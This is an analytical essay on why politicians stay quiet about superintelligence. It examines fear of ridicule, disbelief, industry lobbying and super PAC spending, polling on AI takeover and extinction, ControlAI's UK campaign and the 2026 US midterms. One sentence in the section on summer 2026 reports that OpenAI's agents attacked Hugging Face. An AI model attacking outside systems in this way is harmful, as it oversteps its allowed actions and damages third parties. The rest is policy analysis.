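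Public figures may never hear about superintelligence if the people who brief them are afraid of ridicule. Wasil didn't hide superintelligence or loss of control, but he rarely made them his main point and later wished he had emphasised them more. He found that the culture among AI safety advocates in Washington discouraged him from saying plainly what he believed. CeSIA's head says that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely with him obscure it in public. He says his own organisation removed the page about risks from its website. He also describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had called for "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific risk because the groups worried that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole letter.

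That may have been sensible for each letter and each meeting. But a politician who hears only from such advisers will reasonably conclude that even AI safety groups don't take superintelligence very seriously. The advisers' fear of raising the subject has then left the politician uninformed, rather than afraid.

### Honest disbelief

Many people say nothing about superintelligence because they don't think it will happen, so social pressure isn't needed to explain their silence. Similarly, few politicians announce that they don't expect a crewed landing on Mars in the next ten years, and people don't usually assume they are hiding their views.

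Some of the disbelief advocates meet comes from using ordinary chatbots. A staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that even those weren't very good. One parliamentarian accepted that an AI system could be dangerous but was sure that a company's board would stop it, because that was the board's job. Both were openly giving their opinions, not hiding a belief in superintelligence, though better information might change their minds.

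Other public figures have looked into the question and remained unconvinced. A House of Lords committee took evidence on AI and said that apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence were exaggerated, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It added that catastrophic risks were less likely than near-term ones but that nobody could rule them out. Someone could share this judgement about danger and still expect superintelligence, but it shows that politicians who have studied the subject can be sceptical in public without embarrassment. Such scepticism also has some expert support, since most respondents to the survey of AI researchers published in March 2025 doubted that scaling up current methods would produce even AGI.

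Even among experts, it can be hard to distinguish disbelief from lack of information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts how far they agreed with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with those ideas. Learning the arguments may convince people, but the same correlation would appear if people who already found the subject silly didn't read about it.

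Sincere doubts about superintelligence can also be influenced by what people want to be true. Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth. Someone who has spent a lifetime becoming an excellent lawyer may not want to hear that a machine will soon be better at it, and may judge the evidence harshly without noticing. This could happen, but it is a poor argument against any particular sceptic, because one could equally say that believers enjoy feeling that they live at the most important moment in history.

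People who campaign about superintelligence also have a reason to blame silence on fear, because it lets them suppose that their opponents secretly agree with them. When García Martínez met her first 70 lawmakers, about two thirds did not sign. Some must have been cautious or busy, but the simplest explanation for many of the others is that they weren't persuaded.

### Interest

A politician who says that superintelligence is possible invites the question of what the government will do about it, and most of the obvious answers have drawbacks. Wasil's congressional contacts often asked how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China, and the head of CeSIA says that European governments feel economic pressure to speed up. A minister trying to attract a data centre to a poor region has little to gain from speculating in public about where the technology will lead.

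AI companies also have far better access to politicians than their critics do. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics, according to figures cited by CeSIA's head from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. In the United States, García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI combined. Those lobbyists also work on tax, competition and other issues, and neither figure covers what anyone said about superintelligence. But with this much access, companies that sell AI are likely to be the first to explain it to legislators.

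Baum argued in 2018 that companies might use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He called scepticism "politicized" when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. Tobacco companies did this from the 1950s, when research began to link smoking to cancer. As long as the public thought the science was unsettled, governments had an excuse not to regulate, so the companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe. Oil companies later did the same with global warming, and ExxonMobil ran publicity campaigns that cast doubt on climate science its own scientists had confirmed.

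Baum thought superintelligence would suit the same strategy because large companies might profit from it, honest sceptics had already made many arguments that others could borrow, and nobody can settle the question before such a machine exists. But he found only hints that anyone was using the strategy. He noted that only two of the 45 AGI projects in a survey had dismissed concerns about the risks. He thought the people most likely to be using it at the time were academics trying to protect AI's reputation and funding, which had collapsed before.

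The comparison with tobacco has a weakness. By the time cigarette companies were spreading doubt, researchers had already counted the deaths from smoking. People can doubt superintelligence without ignoring evidence of that kind, so their doubt isn't suspicious in itself. Yampolskiy uses the word "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing AI, but he accepts that scepticism is a fairer word for doubts about future systems, because the evidence is weaker.

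Events have also gone differently than Baum feared. He listed Mark Zuckerberg among the technology leaders who had voiced scepticism, and Zuckerberg's company now has a laboratory named after superintelligence. A company that raises money to build something can hardly tell the public that it can't be built. If companies use the tobacco strategy now, they are more likely to cast doubt on whether superintelligence would be dangerous or whether regulation would help.

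A race with China does not give politicians a reason to avoid saying that superintelligence is possible, either. A politician who thought that superintelligence was coming and would decide which country dominated the century might talk about little else, to win money for the race. National rivalry better explains why governments resist limits on AI.

Of these explanations, only self-interest predicts that people will say different things to different audiences. A chief executive who tells investors that superintelligence is three years away and tells a parliamentary committee that it is too speculative to regulate can't be sincere on both occasions. Researchers could look for such contradictions in earnings calls, lobbying papers and testimony, which all leave a written record.

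### Refusal on principle

Some people who think hard about AI decline to discuss superintelligence as a serious prospect because they believe the discussion itself is harmful. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are among the best known. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper they wrote with others, described language models as systems that string words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter fed the hype about AI and ignored existing harms, which they listed as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

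In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), O'Sullivan explains how such talk could benefit the companies. An executive who warns that AI might end humanity makes the product sound immensely powerful. If he adds that somebody will build it anyway, his own company becomes the responsible choice and needs vast investment to get there first. Compared with human extinction, a handheld device that tracks a warehouse worker's every movement seems a minor problem. O'Sullivan argues that governments have followed this lead. His examples include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strictest requirements on the developers of very large models.

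AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* compares this to the Hyperloop, a plan for passenger capsules in tubes, which it says Elon Musk promoted in 2013 to stop California building a high-speed railway. Construction began two years later, so the example is weak evidence that the strategy works.

O'Shaughnessy argues more moderately that before leaders act on fears of superintelligence, they should ask whether those fears are taking resources from known problems, being used to justify costly policies such as licences that small firms can't afford, or moving decisions into national security meetings from which civil rights groups are absent. He points to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which applied only to future models more powerful than any then available and so did little to constrain the products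 the companies were already selling.

Defenders of the subject reply that the industry didn't invent it. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) points out that philosophers such as Bostrom and Chalmers and scientists such as Hawking took up the idea before technology billionaires did. That answers anyone who thinks the idea began as marketing, but not O'Sullivan, who traces it back to the 1950s himself and objects to what companies have since done with it.

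*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a better reply. The critics' argument requires that talk of extinction causes hype, and that the hype causes people to neglect present harms. The paper gives reasons to doubt both. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and it may have caused the worries about extinction too. Greater investment could also draw more attention to present harms, since companies worry about anything that might damage their brands.

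A critic can accept this and still refuse to discuss superintelligence, because they may object to flattering the companies even if it distracts nobody. But principle can't explain why most politicians are silent, since people who object to the idea tend to say so, often at length. A legislator who avoids superintelligence for the critics' reasons would likely talk about surveillance, bias and working conditions instead, and one who never mentions AI at all is probably not silent on principle.

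### Whether warnings crowd out other concerns

The claim about distraction is unusual in this debate because part of it can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

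One group read five news headlines with opening text about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also asked how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

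The frightening headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. Concern about immediate harms also rose on that scale, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be chance after accounting for the number of things tested. This concern should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two kinds of risk. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

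In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After correction for multiple tests, the P-value was 0.051, just over the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so a few striking results would be likely by chance. The third experiment repeated the question and showed a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment would rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so any distracting effect of the headlines is small.

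This is good evidence about members of the public in the minutes after they read a headline. O'Sullivan and O'Shaughnessy worry mainly about governments, where a committee that spends the morning on one subject can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim but leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

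The evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. Britain set up a taskforce on the most advanced AI, and O'Sullivan says its remit centred on extreme and hypothetical risks. But CeSIA's head complains that the G7's main AI concern this year was child safety, and that its ministers' declaration didn't mention loss of control. García Martínez found that deepfakes made some parliamentarians want to learn more about AI in general, so concern about present harms may lead people to consider superintelligence too. A much better test would be to compare how much time or money regulators spent on existing harms before and after they took up superintelligence, but nobody has done this yet.

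### How to tell fear from disbelief

A politician who is afraid to speak and one who doesn't believe in superintelligence may behave identically in public for years. Comparing what politicians say publicly with what they say anonymously is the most direct way to tell the two apart. Researchers already survey officials about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for example, covers survey waves from 2022 and 2023. An anonymous survey of national legislators could ask whether they think superintelligence is possible within twenty years, and what share of their colleagues they think would say yes. If 50% said yes but the average guess was only 15%, that would be pluralistic ignorance. If 10% said yes and the average guess was also 10%, the legislators' public silence would reflect their actual views.

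Legislators may not trust a promise of anonymity, so social scientists can use a list experiment. Half the legislators, chosen at random, see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "Superintelligence could arrive within twenty years." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of legislators agree with the fifth, although no individual has revealed an opinion. The method needs several hundred participants to give a reasonably precise answer, and they are hard to recruit in a legislature where most members ignore surveys.

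The other useful sign is what people do after they leave office. Those who kept quiet for fear of losing elections should then speak more freely, but those who didn't believe in superintelligence have no reason to start. Clinton fits the first pattern. A year after her defeat, she told a radio interviewer that artificial intelligence "is not our friend", as Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence is not our friend* reports. The former officials who signed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 might fit it too.

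But people who leave office also have more time to read, and AI has improved a great deal in the meantime. A former adviser who was silent in 2016 and alarmed in 2025 may have changed her mind, as Hinton did. It would help to compare former officials with colleagues of the same age and party who stayed in office over the same years. If both groups spoke up at the same rate, leaving office would not explain why the former officials did. Memoirs are less reliable, because people can misremember having worried about something that later turned out to matter. Diaries and emails from the time would be much better evidence of what these officials believed before it was safe to say it.

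## What happens to politicians who speak openly

Politicians who stay silent about superintelligence because they fear the consequences may have misjudged them. Voters might desert a candidate who talks about machines outthinking people, or the AI industry might pay for an opponent's advertisements. But hardly any politician had spoken openly about superintelligence before 2025, so the people who advised and briefed them had to guess what would happen.

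### Blunt claims and modest requests

Nate Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that advocates cause much of the awkwardness themselves, because listeners pick up on their shame. If a visitor brings up extinction apologetically, a senator learns that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe people out in a process that could start in as little as three years.

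Nate Soares's main evidence is the responses he and Yudkowsky got when they asked people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which does not soften its message. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also mostly responded well. Famous people who got an unsolicited email seldom answered, and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

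This is weak evidence about politicians. Soares did not pick the seven people at random, and even if he had, five out of seven would be compatible with anything from about 30% to 96% of such people liking the book. Someone who thought the book was absurd could politely say they were busy. Some of the praise amounted to saying that people should discuss the subject, which a sceptic could agree with. Few of these people had to win elections.

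The elected officials' responses are more informative. Most declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but at the time Soares was writing, none of them would endorse it publicly. This is consistent with preference falsification, but also with politeness, since private praise carries no risk. Still, at least some politicians evidently thought that a public endorsement would hurt them in some way.

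Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill that, by Soares's account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if watered down further. Soares thought it was too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were talking about AI rules as a burden on an ordinary industry, and he found this understandable, because annual paperwork is a strange request if you think everyone might die. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

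Modest requests require fewer legislators to believe that superintelligence is possible. A legislator who thinks it is a fantasy can still vote for safety reports, but probably not for a bill that assumes it is possible. The drawback is that a modest bill gives nobody a reason to find out whether it is. The friend later said that the endorsements had slightly changed their view of the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can voice without seeming extreme, but added that bluntness working in 2025 does not show that it would have worked in 2023.

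A reader who commented on the essay finds it annoying when people present a contentious claim as obvious. Another pointed out that confidence does not require an extreme position. Someone who believes that there is a real risk and that society should do more about it can say so without embarrassment. Soares mainly objects to people who say less than they believe, such as someone who warns of "unlikely but extreme cases" but privately thinks the danger is substantial. Sunak used almost those words in 2023, but only he knows whether he was being timid or saying what he believed.

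### A campaign in Parliament

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is the closest thing to a test of Soares's advice, although it combines both approaches. In its campaign statement, the group mentions extinction but asks only for binding regulation, not a ban. The group reports that its staff met 84 lawmakers between November 2024 and May 2025, and that about one in three decided to support the campaign.

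Support then grew, and 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza (2026) and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. About three staff did this work, starting with no parliamentary contacts.

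The evaluation comes from outside ControlAI but is not independent of it. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft, and the authors conclude that ControlAI deserves more money. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

ControlAI's campaign ranked at or near the top for speed in a comparison with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI won 93 supporters at Westminster in sixteen months, or about 70 a year. However, the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a single year, and ControlAI took longer to sign up roughly half as many MPs. The Pledge had a popular cause, sympathetic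 newspapers and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, so ControlAI still did well for a group whose subject few MPs had thought about.

It is harder to say how much of this ControlAI caused. Some of the signatories might have said much the same thing anyway, as AI improved and filled the news, and there is no comparison group of similar lawmakers whom ControlAI did not contact. The campaign held a little over 160 meetings. If each was with a different politician, a 48.5% success rate would account for about 78 signatures, leaving almost 50 people who signed without a meeting. The evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to the 10,000 or so emails that British subscribers sent to politicians. The rest may have heard about the campaign from colleagues, which would be some evidence that signing did not embarrass those colleagues.

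The rise from one in three to almost one in two could mean that the staff got better at briefing, that AI became more worrying, or that signing became easier as more people signed. The campaign's other effects include two debates in the Lords and an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency.

The campaign cannot show how voters would treat a politician who signed. The last general election was in July 2024, before the campaign began, so no MP has had to defend a signature at one, and peers never have to. At most about 7% of MPs had signed by May 2026, and they are probably the ones who expected signing to harm them least.

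### What voters think

Voters seem more willing to worry about superintelligence than politicians are to mention it. The table gives five American polls, two taken before the AI incidents of summer 2026 and three after they began. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, commissioned the earliest poll. The others appear in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reports Politico's figures, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

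| Date | Sponsor or pollster, and sample | Question, in outline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| 28 February–2 March 2026 | Fox News, 1,004 registered voters | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned, 47% less so or not at all |
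| Early September 2026 | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| | | Whether to pause AI development | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| October 2026 | ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, adults | Risk of human extinction from AI | 33% high |

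Support for a pause was 20 points higher in the Data for Progress poll than in Politico's a few days later, partly because far more people in Politico's poll gave no opinion. Among those who took a side, 73% supported the bill in the first poll and 61% supported a pause in the second. The questions also differed. Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, asked about a temporary pause and a ban together, so its poll can't show how many people would have supported either one alone.

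None of these polls included a question on whether superintelligence is possible. Someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity presumably thinks it could become very powerful, but they may be imagining a virus that a terrorist designs with a chatbot. In the October poll, fewer people rated extinction as a high risk than any other danger listed. Far more saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or of AI eliminating many jobs (65%). A politician who raises superintelligence is therefore talking about something many voters fear, but other AI risks worry them more.

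By mid-2026, only about 7% of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or losing control of AI, while 52% of voters in March said they were very worried about AI taking control. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two groups, because pollsters raise the subject with voters, who can answer without consequences. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question anonymously.

There seems to be no study of how well politicians estimate public opinion on AI, but David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' views on nine other issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. The researchers suggest that this may be because conservative citizens were more likely to contact politicians.

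Something similar could happen with AI, because politicians hear so much from the industry. At the British department responsible for technology, ministers' meetings about AI included almost nine industry voices for every one from outside the industry, according to lgonza. A minister who judged public opinion from these meetings would think people were much keener on AI than they are. But this is only an analogy, because the nine issues included old arguments such as gun control and abortion, where politicians had years of elections to learn from. They may make larger or quite different mistakes about a new issue.

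### The industry's money

American politicians also faced a new threat in August 2025, when investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. It began with about $100 million and copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of building up a large fund and spending it against candidates who favoured strict rules. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of technology companies, said its aim was to scare lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety" (quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

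The first target of a pro-AI super PAC was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI and was running for Congress. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an advertisement against him and another supporting a Texas Republican. The Texas advertisement was about investment in American technology and never mentioned AI, which suggests that even the industry's strategists doubted AI would win votes.

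Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after the network had spent more than $8 million against him. Nobody knows whether he would have won without that spending, so his loss does not clearly show that politicians face the penalty they fear. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in that district did not reject the subject.

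The attack also hurt the network. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes an analysis by *The Intercept*, which found that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

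Money was also available to candidates who favoured regulation. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions*, using federal filings, that committees on the industry's side spent $27.9 million and those that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. NDTV Profit gives higher totals, based partly on Public First's own numbers: at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. On either count, a candidate who called for regulation could hope for at least as much spending in support as in opposition.

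The networks' success rates are weak evidence of whether speaking out helps politicians. Leading the Future's candidates won at least 41 of 48 races, or 85%, and Public First's won 10 of 17, or 59%. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. The most it spent on a competitive general election was about $4.8 million for the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost.

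The money did not reliably buy silence either. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who eventually supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, said that AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids".

A state legislator who saw $8 million go into one House primary might still decide to avoid the subject without ever being targeted, and election results would not show this. But Bores had written a law that imposed duties on companies, and there is no sign that the network went after anyone merely for saying that superintelligence was possible.

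### Whether the subject moved votes

Several candidates with a record on advanced AI won in November. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who made his work on AI regulation in the Colorado legislature central to his campaign. Rutinel's win is more impressive because he won a swing seat. However, the Colorado law he worked on, as first passed, mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, so his win is not direct evidence of how voters respond to candidates who discuss superintelligence. Ansari, who had helped introduce the bill to ban superintelligence, won re-election.

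Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders have probably gone further than anyone else in Congress, and none of their Senate seats was up for election. This may be part of why they felt free to speak, though all three have held strong opinions about technology companies for years.

Democrats attacked the AI industry and won both chambers of Congress, but the attacks may not explain the win. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which less than 1% said these were the most important issue. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan also found AI at the bottom of the list of what drove people's votes, at 1%.

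These figures are compatible. A voter who cares most about prices can still say that AI was a major factor, especially when a pollster offers it as one of several. Neither question shows whether AI changed anyone's choice, because someone who already planned to vote for the Democrat could give the same answers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #85*, note that even more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, although their organisation would have good reason to claim a victory.

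Some commentators think attacking the industry did not help. The Blaze's opinion piece *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites Adam Kovacevich, founder of a technology industry group, as finding that Democrats running for governor did better if they did not support bans on data centres. That comparison is no better as evidence, because a Democrat in a conservative state would have reason not to support a ban, and other things about the state would also make the race harder or easier.

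Most of the argument was about data centres. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Mills reports complaints about electricity bills, water and the environment. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) counts 659 Democratic election advertisements that mentioned data centres, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. It says the pro-regulation groups succeeded because they turned an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns such as jobs, children's safety and noisy data centres.

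If that is right, it supports the people who advise making modest requests. Groups with donors who fear superintelligence had tens of millions of dollars to spend on any message they liked, and they mostly chose messages about other things. But hardly anyone ran mainly on superintelligence, so we can't tell from the election how such a candidate would have done. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did mention extinction, saying that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own creation could cause it. He said this in his victory speech, just after winning another six-year term, and he was reporting the billionaires' warning rather than giving his own.

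### Before and after the summer of 2026

Much of the most striking support for a ban came after events that would have made almost anyone more willing to speak. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, people still in the industry agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams. Politicians who raised the subject that week could cite the morning's news and the people building the technology, without first having to explain what superintelligence was, as they would have had to in 2023.

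The letter from more than 70 British lawmakers and the American bills to ban superintelligence both date from that September, so neither is good evidence of what would have happened to politicians who spoke earlier. Better evidence comes from ControlAI's first 125 signatories, who had signed by May, and the roughly 40 members of Congress who had discussed AGI or a loss of control by the middle of the year. None of them seems to have suffered much for it. Sanders had introduced his moratorium on data centres even earlier, in March.

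But people who expect to be punished for speaking usually don't speak. The early speakers were probably those with the safest seats, the strongest convictions or a reputation for unusual opinions, so their experience may be a poor guide to what would have happened to a cautious minister with a small majority. A much better test than counting signatures would be to find politicians who spoke for reasons unrelated to how safe they felt, for example because a journalist happened to ask them, and compare their later careers with those of similar colleagues who were not asked. Nobody appears to have tried this.

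The polls do not show how much the summer changed voters' minds either, because none of them used the same question before and after it. The groups that worry most may have changed, though. In March, Republicans were among the groups most concerned that AI would take control of humans, at 58%. In October, only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. The questions differed, and extinction is a more extreme outcome than losing control. But between the two polls, President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and voters often adjust their opinions to match their party's leader.

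If that explains the figures, speaking openly may have become less politically risky for Democrats and riskier for Republicans over the same few months. Hawley accepted that risk the day after the election, when he became the most senior Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). He will not face voters again until 2030.
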